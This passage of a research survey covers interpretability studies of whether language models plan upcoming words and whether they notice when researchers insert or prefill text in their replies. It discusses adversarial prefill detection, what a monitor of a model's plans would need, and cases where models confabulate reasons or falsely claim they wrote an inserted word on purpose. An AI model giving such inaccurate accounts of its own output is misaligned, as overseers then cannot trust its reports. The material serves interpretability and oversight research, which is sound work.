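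The best-known causal evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, meaning that it wrote a sensible line and chose a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

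To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers needed units that are easier to interpret than single neurons, which tend to respond to many unrelated things. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Then they worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it.

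Some of the most important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

Because the transcoder only approximates the model, the researchers checked the result by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from a different poem, "green" became a likely last word, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change at any other token had no effect.

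The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in the middle of the line. The version that ends in "habit" has no comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

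Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. The researchers also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are ones where it succeeded.

Even in the rabbit couplet, the model had not settled on a single word, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Only a word outside these candidates, such as "green", would have been a clear mismatch with the plan.

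### Which models plan, and for what

Other models can write a similar couplet without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it early removed that word, as well as changing the next word and something in between. They found no planning by this standard. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end, so the model seems to have improvised.

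The same model did plan in some short programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the resulting code failed its test. In other tasks, and sometimes for neighbouring tokens in the same task, the model improvised.

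Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in simpler sentences. By their definition, a plan for a later word must cause the model to write both that word and something earlier that prepares for it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" from the start, but it would write "is" whatever the capital was. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" is a better test, because the model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

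They tried hundreds of such sentences on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold helped models that had got the article wrong, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is far more common and the models write it by default. A Spanish version, with a choice between "el" and "la", mostly failed, and they found few planning features to change.

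The Qwen3 models planned little when writing couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it attended to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

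Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a much more positive conclusion. They averaged the activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

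Maar and colleagues tested whether the models had chosen the earlier words of a line to fit its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the gap. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, they chose that rhyme at a similar rate. In all 23 models, steering towards a different answer to a question also changed the preceding article, from "an" before "eye" to "a" before "heart". The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

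Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen selected rhyme features with a rule that missed many of them, and they left the first line in place when they tested the second. Maar and colleagues steered with whole activations, at whichever layer and position had the largest effect.

It is also somewhat unclear what steering at the end of the first line changes. In most models, it worked well only on the line's last word, which determines the rhyme. Altering the activations there might make a model process "wing" as if it were "light". That would change how the model reads the first line, and could affect the rhyme even if the model had no plan for the second line.

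*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined the last word and the line break separately. Probes were first trained on ordinary text, where they predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better. In each of the three model families, the signal was strongest in the largest model.

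They then used patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they patched activations from a line ending in "fear" into the same line ending in "fright", and one model completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at a single position. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

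| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. About halfway through its layers, a few attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention mechanism) copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and five of them account for most of the effect. In the other large models, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but the models relied on the last word instead. The figures come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each, but they fit the results of Maar and colleagues, who could steer effectively at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B.

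So a model does not necessarily use information that can be decoded from it, and size alone does not determine whether it does, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Where a model gets the rhyme affects what a monitor needs. If the model works from "fright" in the first line, a later check on the rhyme needs only the text. But nothing in the first line determines the choice of "rabbit" over "habit", so checking that choice would require the model's own earlier state.

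Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason planning appears late. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" as its next input, so failing to plan does little harm. A model that learns from its own text must continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. Developers now train many models this way. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026, which may plan more than those described here.

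### When the text goes against the plan

Hanna and Ameisen also tested what models do when the text contradicts the plan. They gave models the wrong article, such as "a" where "accountant" should follow, and recorded the next word. With the right article, the models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time. With the wrong one, the best models still produced it 30 to 40% of the time, even though the result was ungrammatical. When the models wrote another word, they may have abandoned the plan or never planned the expected noun.

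In a second version, the prompt was an arithmetic problem about a group of animals, a few of which had left, followed by "there is" or "there are". Small models gave the right number regardless of the verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were much less accurate after the wrong verb. If three dogs remained and the verb was "is", they tended to write "1".

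In that case, the larger models changed the answer to fit the text, which turned an inserted grammatical error into a false statement. The small models kept the right number, but perhaps only because they are less sensitive to grammar. Neither response shows that a model detected a mismatch. The results show that a plan can change as soon as the text departs from it, so a monitor that checked only the model's current state might find nothing wrong, although the activations from before the inserted verb would still be in the KV cache.

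### Holding a word without writing it

A model can also represent a word that it is not going to write. In the study that includes the "bread" test, Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In a comparison condition, Lindsey told them not to think about it. At each token of the sentence, Lindsey measured how closely the activations lined up with a concept vector for the word, and compared this with how closely they lined up with vectors for other unrelated words.

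About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the representation of "aquariums" was strong when the model was told to think about the word. It was weaker, but still slightly above zero, when the model was told not to. The signal spiked on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. All the models showed a difference between the two instructions, and the difference was typically larger in older models. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as asking directly. Just mentioning it, as in "I often think about aquariums", produced a much weaker difference or none.

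The models differed most in the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still present there, which Lindsey compares to a "motor impulse", as if the model were about to say it. In Opus 4.1, the word had faded to the level of the unrelated words, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote.

The explanation may be fairly simple. Lindsey notes that attention already carries some trace of earlier words to every later position. The instruction to think about aquariums may mark the sentence as a place to bring in more of that trace, using machinery that developed for handling requests to talk about a topic. It is less clear how Opus 4.1 removes the word before the final layer.

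A researcher who found "aquariums" in the middle layers might wrongly conclude that the model was about to write it. A word in the activations counts as intended only if it also steers the output towards itself, as "rabbit" did, so the absence of "aquariums" from the finished sentence is not an error. The experiment does show, however, that Opus 4.1 can keep a word in its activations without writing it, which a model would need to do to store a target while writing other things.

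### From a plan to a check

In at least one model, the plan for a rhyme remains accessible after the model starts writing the rhyming line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that attend to the end of a couplet's first line from every token of the second. They affect the output mainly near the end of the second line, where the rhyme is due. In four couplets, patching in only these two heads' activations from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. The heads use the stored rhyme to choose the next word, but there is no sign that they compare it with words already written.

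Models may also be unable to report information that guides their writing. Dong and colleagues had models estimate the length of an answer in tokens before giving it. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real length. Models further trained as assistants did slightly better, but probes reading the activations did far better than either. But a model might represent that an answer will be long and still be unable to turn this into a number of tokens. A single intended word should be easier to recover, and the "bread" experiment suggests that a model can consult its earlier state after the text has appeared.

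## Can a model compare what it wrote with what it was about to write?

A model that answers that the word "bread" was not its own may have used a stored trace of its own prediction, but it could also have reached the right answer in a simpler way. In *How might LLMs detect injected tokens?*, the blogger kindgracekind describes a reply that starts "You're absolutely" and was about to continue with "right". Someone inserts "wrong" instead, and the model goes on "to question yourself! You're on the right track." This smooth recovery doesn't show whether the model detected the change.

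A model could register the change in three ways. It could read the text as any other reader would and notice that a word doesn't fit. It could recompute how likely it would have been to write that word. Or it could remember what it predicted before the word appeared, using traces of that prediction in the KV cache.

### Reading, recomputing and remembering

A reader can spot inserted text from the words on the page alone, whether or not they wrote any of it. kindgracekind compares this to noticing where one blog commenter stops and another begins. A single odd word provides little evidence, while a longer insertion with different spelling and tone is easier to spot. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes a similar point about temperature. Models can apparently tell whether a text was sampled at a high or low temperature, but so can people, because high-temperature text is more erratic.

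Recomputing also starts from the visible text, but the model interprets it using its own tendencies in choosing words. When someone asks whether it meant to say "bread", the model rereads the sentence, works out which word it would probably have produced, and finds that "bread" is unlikely. Another model could try this too, but would be less accurate because its tendencies are different.

The model relies on attention to remember what it was about to write. When it processes "wrong", it can attend to the position of "absolutely", where it was already forming the prediction "right". kindgracekind points out that keys and values hold only part of the information in the activations and don't include the final probabilities, and that if the model considered many words about equally likely, there is no definite prediction to compare with. Also, a layer can attend only to what the layer below computed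 at earlier positions, so a prediction that forms near the end of the stack is available only to the last few layers of later positions, which leaves little room to use it.

A language model reading its own output resembles the outer half of Levelt's perceptual loop, in which speakers listen to what they have said aloud. But Levelt's speakers compare what they hear with the message they meant to convey, and the model would have no such message if it were only reading. The inner half of the loop, in which speakers inspect a word before saying it, has no counterpart in a language model, because the model's word doesn't exist until the software picks it, and by then it is in the text.

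Recomputing has no obvious equivalent in theories of speech. It is more like reading an old, unsigned note and deciding from its contents whether you wrote it.

Remembering an earlier prediction resembles the forward models, which compare an expectation with a result. It is even closer to the compromise that Nozari describes, in which the production system's earlier state serves as the target. Her objection that the brain may have no second entry for "cat" to check the first against doesn't apply here, because the network represents the word it predicts at one position and the word it receives at the next. But the parallel is incomplete, because an efference copy duplicates a command that the brain has already issued, while a language model makes its prediction before the software chooses a word. An unlikely word that the software drew by chance therefore looks the same as one that a person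 inserted.

Conflict monitoring's nearest equivalent is entropy, and it matches none of these routes. Both conflict and entropy depend only on the candidate words, not on which word follows.

A more basic difference between models and people is that a model's intention can largely be recovered from a transcript, while a person's can't be fully recovered. A network with the same weights computes essentially the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so a fresh copy of the model that processes the conversation from the beginning rebuilds the cache, including any trace of what the original was about to write. Recomputing an intention and remembering it will therefore usually give the same answer, and researchers can't distinguish them from the model's replies alone.

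In a follow-up post, kindgracekind suggests some tests that don't alter the model's internals. One is to have the model generate text after a few extra spaces, remove the spaces so that every token shifts position, and see whether the model gets worse at finding insertions. The shift may not disrupt much, since the model will form new predictions when it rereads the text, and many models encode the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions. Another test is to have two models look for insertions in each other's text as well as their own. But as kindgracekind acknowledges, a model might do better on its own text simply because the style is familiar.

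### Making a model accept a forced word

Lindsey first ran the "bread" test on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. Lindsey then repeated the test with the same text, but added the forced word's concept vector to the activations at the sentence, before the forced word, at five strengths and a range of layers.

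Claude Opus 4.1 typically denied intending the word when the vector was absent. Adding the vector made these denials significantly less frequent, but only within a certain range of layers.

Lindsey used three controls to test more mundane explanations. The first was to inject vectors for unrelated words, which should also work if any disturbance makes the model more likely to accept the forced word. The second was to measure how accurately the model could copy out the sentence, which it should fail to do if the vector overwrote the sentence so that the model in effect read "bread" there. The third was to inject the "bread" vector after the forced word, at the question about whether the word was an accident. This should also work if the model accepted "bread" merely because bread was present in its activations while it answered, but it had no similar effect.

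Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects among the Claude models, though many of the others showed some. Lindsey measured each effect against whichever baseline had fewer denials, either no injection or an unrelated word, which makes the comparison stricter. But each model's figure comes from its best combination of strength and layer. With only 50 pairs, picking the best of many combinations can produce a small effect by chance, so the weaker results deserve some caution.

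When the model accepted a forced word, it also made up a reason for using it. In one case, the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently. In the "bread" example, the model offered a reason, recognised that it was bizarre and backed away from it. The word had come from a random list, so both explanations were confabulations, even though the model's yes or no depended on its earlier activations.

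The effect peaked slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. In a related experiment with the same prompt, Lindsey injected a concept and let the model name a word itself. The model named the concept best, while still able to copy the sentence, when he injected it about two thirds of the way through the layers. Injection at that depth did not make the model accept a forced word.

This result counts against the simplest version of remembering, in which the model checks "bread" against the word it was finally going to say. If it did that, the injection that best changes that word should also best change the verdict. A check in the middle layers would explain the result, because it could use only what earlier positions had computed by that depth. The model would then be comparing "bread" with an early, approximate form of its prediction, or perhaps just with a record of concepts associated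 with the sentence.

Lindsey suggests that the comparison might take place in concordance heads, a kind of attention head that Anthropic researchers had already described. Attention matches a query from the current position against earlier keys. In these heads, the query would represent the word that appeared and the key would represent the word the model had been about to write, so the strength of the match would indicate whether the two agree. Training could plausibly produce such heads, because knowing whether recent text was likely helps a model predict what follows, and an assistant can use the same signal to resist manipulative prefills. But the experiment did not look for these heads, so the idea is only a hypothesis.

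kindgracekind objects that an injected vector may change what the model reports without revealing how it detected the forced word in the first place. The last control weakens this objection, since the vector works only if it comes before the forced word. It doesn't remove it, though. The model might normally reject "bread" just by reading, and still take an injected "bread" as a reason to accept it. To show that the model normally relies on a stored prediction, researchers would have to erase the prediction and see whether the model stops disowning forced words.

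### Confidence on a model's own text

A model might also react to a mismatch without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks for such a reaction in the entropy of a model's predictions. A base model's predictions never affect the text it learns from. Once developers train it to act as an assistant, its output becomes its later input, so it may benefit from recognising text it generated itself (on-policy text).

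G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own (on-policy) text than on other text. The size of the gap depends on the comparison text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, but web pages are probably less predictable than chatbot answers for any reader.

A fairer test used 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and answers from five post-trained models. Each model processed all the answers as if they were its own turn in a conversation. Each had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result can't come from one model writing unusually predictable text. Llama's entropy was lower on its own answers even when they appeared in the user's turn or without any chat format, though the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no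 such difference.

The advantage was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, but it grew steadily with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

To find out when the advantage arises in training, G. and Lindsey measured OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion parameters, at four stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Advantage on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | Essentially none |
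| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse answers | In all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that software can check | Larger in all three formats |

The effect thus appears before reinforcement learning, the only one of these stages in which the model learns from text it generates during training. G. and Lindsey find this surprising and cannot fully explain it. Training only on the assistant's turns may make the model more confident in those turns, and that confidence may then build on itself.

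The advantage also isn't limited to the assistant's usual voice. When the researchers told all five models to write as pirates, or as scientists, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When Llama wrote under one persona and read under another, its entropy was lowest when the two matched, especially when both were the default assistant.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. It may not require any judgement about authorship, since a model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability. Detecting mismatches depends on whether an unlikely token changes the model's later behaviour.

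### How a surprising token affects the next prediction

To test this, the researchers took a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution. They added one token with surprisal S and recorded the entropy of the distribution that followed, H′. They did this with 20 tokens per context, from the most likely to much less likely ones. Writing ΔH for H′ − H, they found a roughly linear relation:

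ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to the entropy. The sensitivity, a, determines how strongly the next distribution responds to that excess. The intercept, β, is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

Suppose that H is 0.5 nats and a is 0.2. These numbers are made up, as are the two values of β in the table, which gives the next entropy for three different tokens:

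| Surprisal of the added token | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.42 nats | 0.27 nats |
| 0.5 nats | 0.50 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 1.5 nats | 0.70 nats | 0.55 nats |

For the last row, the relative excess is (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2. Multiplying by 0.2 gives an increase of 40%, or 10% after subtracting the 30% for β.

Both models became less certain after an unusually surprising token, and this sensitivity was similar for the base model on web text and the post-trained model on web text and in a chat. In a chat, the post-trained model also became more certain after a token that was no more surprising than expected. The intercept was strongly negative there, but near zero for both models on web text.

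The equation also explains how confidence can build up. Entropy is average surprisal, so at a temperature of 1 the excess averages zero, and with β near zero the entropy should stay about the same. At lower temperatures, sampling favours likely tokens, so the excess is negative on average and the entropy should fall. The base version of Llama behaved this way when it continued web text.

There are two reasons for caution about the fit. Both sides of the equation are divided by H, so both tend to be large where H is small, and this alone can create some correlation. The chat measurements also come from the end of the prompt, where an answer begins. The start of an answer may be less constrained than what follows, which would contribute to a negative β.

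Steering gives more direct evidence. G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by the surprisal of the token it had just received and averaged each group. Steering towards the averages for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards those for unsurprising tokens lowered it. Applying the same method to the model's representation of its own entropy had almost no effect. Steering that representation across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text.

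So the network represents how far the latest token departed from its prediction, and this affects what it does next. This counts as responding to a mismatch if "intended output" means only the next-token distribution, which is its narrowest sense. It isn't clear whether the network gets this information from the cache or recomputes it when the token arrives. The response is also quite unlike that of Burgess and Nozari's simulated speaker, whose production system received stronger input after high conflict and so made fewer errors. In a language model, a surprising token spreads out the probabilities for the next one, which makes another unexpected token more likely.

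### Departing from a planned topic

G. and Lindsey next looked at a broader kind of intention, the choice of topic. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. One prompt in each pair was open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. The model's answers to the open prompts could show whether it had a preferred topic.

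Across 50 answers to each open prompt at a temperature of 1, the post-trained Llama returned to the same topic far more often than the base model did and named fewer topics overall, in all eight domains. This shows that the model's choices are predictable, but it could still make each choice only when it reaches the word. The results on rhyme planning make it plausible that the model chooses earlier, but don't establish that it does so for these prompts.

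The researchers then took the start of the model's answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and inserted it as the start of the model's response to either that prompt or the open one. The words were the model's own in both cases, but they could conflict with a topic it had chosen only when they followed the open prompt. The researchers measured entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens, in ten continuations per condition. In every domain, the post-trained model had higher entropy after the open prompt. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrowed a question that it would otherwise have left open.

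G. and Lindsey interpret this as an effect of contradicting a stored plan. But the two conditions also use different questions, and "Think of a food" may leave more ways to continue than "Describe haggis". The base model's reversed result counts against this alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the two models handle questions differently. A better test would use the open prompt in both conditions and compare a prefill about the model's favourite food with an equally natural one about another food.

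### Swapping the stored question

Lastly, G. and Lindsey asked Llama to report prefills. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, and told it to answer the question, examine its answer and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

They then altered what the model could consult when giving its verdict. The researchers replaced the KV cache entries for the user's question, which also hold anything the model computed while processing it, with the ones from the other prompt in the pair. The visible text stayed the same. The swap worked in both directions:

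| Question in the text | Start of the reply | Stored question after the swap | Original verdict | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | The model's own choice, for example pizza | Describe haggis | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Think of a food | "Haggis is", inserted by the researchers | Describe haggis | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap produced a false "prefilled" verdict in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to swap. Swapping from the first token of the reply worked in five. The researchers tested the opposite direction in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward, it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in chemical elements.

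The swap also worked when the researchers waited until the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it. By then the model had processed every token of the answer with the original question in the cache. The swap couldn't change any surprise those tokens had caused, yet it changed the verdict. The model must therefore make the comparison, or at least the part that decides the verdict, when it needs to give that verdict.

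This is the best reason to think that the verdict and the changes in entropy come from different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey also tested the idea directly. They measured how the swap changed the information that attention brought in at each layer, then separated the part of that change along the directions in which the network represents entropy and surprise from the rest. Adding only the entropy and surprise part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap.

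The second test shows that the verdict doesn't depend on reading a stored surprise signal from the user's question. Together with the timing, this makes a single shared mechanism unlikely. But the swap replaces one question with another, so most of what it transfers probably concerns topics such as haggis. The network could still compare the topics and then represent the result as surprise in later processing, which the test left intact.

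Separate mechanisms would help to reconcile some earlier findings. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery found that a chat model, unlike its base version, could reliably tell its own writing from people's. The text's predictability did little to explain the model's judgements. Other researchers had found that models prefer their own text largely because it is predictable to them. These findings can both be true if preference depends on predictability and explicit judgement depends on something else. People can have a similar split. Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after their real errors, but the errors they reported matched what they saw on the screen.

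The model's explanations for its verdicts are a poor guide to either mechanism. In one transcript without a swap, Llama correctly reported a prefill in an answer about the colour blue, explaining that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had told it to look for changes of style. The swaps indicate that Llama's verdicts depend heavily on the stored question, but Llama did not mention that question in its explanation.

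### Intention or relevance?

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the user's question and compares it with the reply. But the entries they swapped contain the question itself, along with any plan. After the swap, the model may treat "Describe haggis" as the question it had to answer. Anyone who saw an essay on pizza below that question would suspect interference, but would accept "Haggis is" as a good reply. This would explain both changed verdicts without any stored intention.

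The verdicts before the swap are a little harder to explain this way. Haggis is a food, so an answer about it is relevant to the open question, yet the model reported a prefill. It may have detected the prefill from the phrasing. When Llama answered a similar question freely, it began "The concept I've chosen to explain is". "Haggis is" is an abrupt start by comparison, and the instructions asked the model to consider whether the first sentence used phrasing it would naturally choose. A check on how well the reply fits the question, in topic and wording, could therefore produce all four verdicts in the table.

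The study's controls don't show whether the model compares its answer with a plan or checks its relevance to the question. Making the swap after the answer rules out the possibility that it worked by changing the answer, but a relevance check could also happen at that point. The test with entropy and surprise doesn't distinguish the two either, since both the plan and the question would lie mostly outside those directions.

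Lindsey's "bread" experiment does better in one respect, because any word is an acceptable answer to a request for whatever comes to mind. But adding the "bread" vector at the sentence may have made "bread" seem more relevant to it, even though the model could still copy out the sentence's words. The unrelated-word control doesn't rule this out, because an unrelated vector would not make "bread" seem more relevant. A simple extra control would be to force words that suit the sentence but that the model would hardly ever choose. For a sentence about bread baking in an oven, "flour" is relevant whether or not the model was going to say it. If the model disowned such words as readily as random ones, relevance could not be the explanation.

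Two other studies come closer to separating a check on relevance from a check on intention. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, inserted harmless, unrelated text at the start of some models' replies, then asked, as Lindsey had, whether the reply was an accident. Qwen3-14B described 84% of these replies as intended, the same share as for replies it had written without interference. Either check should have caught many of the altered replies, so this model doesn't seem to have relied on either one. Gemma-3-27B described only 14% as intended, compared with 49% of its own replies. It evidently detected something, but because the inserted text was both irrelevant and unintended, the result can't show which of the two mattered.

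Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, held relevance roughly constant. They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text that argued either for or against the model's usual choice. Of the four models that detected insertions better than chance, three were significantly more likely to report text that went against their preference. Both kinds of text answer the question, so relevance can't explain that difference. But a model with a stable preference can work out again what it would have chosen, so the models could have either recomputed their choice or remembered it.

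A decisive experiment would change only the model's plan. Researchers would first have to find the part of the activations that determines which food the model will write about in reply to "Think of a food". Changing that part should switch the answer from pizza to sushi, while the model can still repeat the question and rate both foods as suitable. Researchers would then let the model write about pizza and, once it had finished, change only the stored plan to sushi. Pizza would remain just as relevant, and the phrasing would still be the model's own. If the model then classified its answer as prefilled, that judgment would have to depend on the plan. The reverse test would insert an answer about sushi in the model's usual style and check whether changing the plan to sushi made the model accept the answer as its own.

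The technique for such a test largely exists. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes steering a model only while it builds the KV cache for an exchange whose text is already fixed, then removing the steering before asking the question. Any effect on the answer must then come through the cache. Isolating the plan would be harder, because the same activations may represent both the food the model has chosen and the foods that suit the question. A changed verdict would be strong evidence that the model compares its text with a stored intention, but an unchanged verdict would be weaker evidence against this, since the researchers might have altered the wrong part of the cache.

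## How often do models notice that their text has been changed?

Researchers can measure how often models notice altered text without determining how the models do it. They change part of a model's output, then either examine what it writes next or ask it whether the text is its own. Detection rates range from zero to almost 100%, depending on the change, the model and the question.

### Replacing a single word

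Cetoli's benchmark, in which a program replaces "the" with an unrelated word while the model is writing, covers 19 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 easy factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, once with each of 101 replacements, for 10,100 trials per model. One hundred replacements named everyday objects, such as "canoe" and "doormat". The last was "Mandela effect", a term for false memories that many people share, which Cetoli added as a hint.

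The program replaces "the" every time the model writes it, so a model that tries to explain the odd word may produce it again in the explanation. The program usually makes an exception when "the" directly follows a quotation mark, so that a model can still name the missing word.

Three of the 19 models also served as judges and labelled each reply by majority vote. They recorded whether the reply remarked on the odd word, whether it stated that one word had replaced another, whether it still gave the right answer, and whether it derailed, meaning that it became incoherent, repeated itself or fixated on the odd word. A reply could receive several labels.

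Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies derailed, 12% to 48% still gave the right answer, and 1% to 46% remarked on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that one word had replaced another, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies.

When models did remark on the word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-14B told the user that "doormat" seemed to be a typo in the question. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had written "scarf" to be playful. Gemma 4 31B began its answer about Australia with "Canoeberra is canoeberra", then corrected this to "Canberra" without giving a reason.

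Some replies that earned the strictest label were still wrong about what had happened, so accurate reports are even rarer than 0.1%. Qwen2.5-72B was about to list the days of the week when the program replaced its word "the" with "hammock". The model treated "hammock" as the missing first day and wrote that it should be "Sunday". Another model described a replacement but wrote that it was in the user's question.

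This standard is demanding, though, because nobody had told the models that someone might interfere, and nothing in their input marks a word as inserted. Without that information, a typo is a sensible guess. The share of replies that remark on the odd word is a better measure of noticing, because naming a replacement also requires a correct guess about the cause.

### Surprise without comment

Cetoli also measured how the replacements affected the models' predictions. The measure is the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each inserted word, minus the average for the model's normal answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The table gives the results for five of them.

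| Model | Rise in surprisal | Remarked on the odd word | Derailed | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 nats | 46% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 nats | 13% | 97% | 12% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 nats | 3% | 82% | 28% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.30 nats | 1% | 62% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 nats | 1% | 79% | 36% |

The models with the largest rise in surprisal were not the ones that commented most. In the published figures for all 19 models, the correlation between the two is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Cetoli concludes that being disturbed by a wrong word and remarking on it are different capacities.

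The gap is real, but the rise in surprisal doesn't show that a model compared the odd word with the one it had been about to write. Almost any system that predicts text will become less certain after "canoe" appears in the wrong place, whoever wrote the sentence. A useful control would have each model read the same altered answers in the user's turn, as G. and Lindsey did with unaltered ones. The baseline is also rough, because it averages over a whole normal answer. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough method would continue the unaltered answer for eight tokens from the point of each replacement.

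A model's family predicted how often it commented better than its size did. The five models that commented most all belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family or derive from it, while the newer Qwen3.6 27B commented in only 5% of replies. Training a model to reason may help a little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, which builds on Qwen2.5-32B, commented in 42% of replies, compared with 33% for the original.

The "Mandela effect" hint raised the overall share of replies with a remark from 16% to 22%, but it also raised the share that derailed from 78% to 89%. With the hint, Qwen2.5-14B commented more often (78%, up from 46%) and Qwen2.5-72B less often (10%, down from 45%).

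All the models had to fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, which excluded the most capable ones. Cetoli also stored some of them with lower numerical precision to save space, which can change how a model behaves. Every model received the same standard prompt format, so some that can reason before answering may not have done so.

### Inserting a passage

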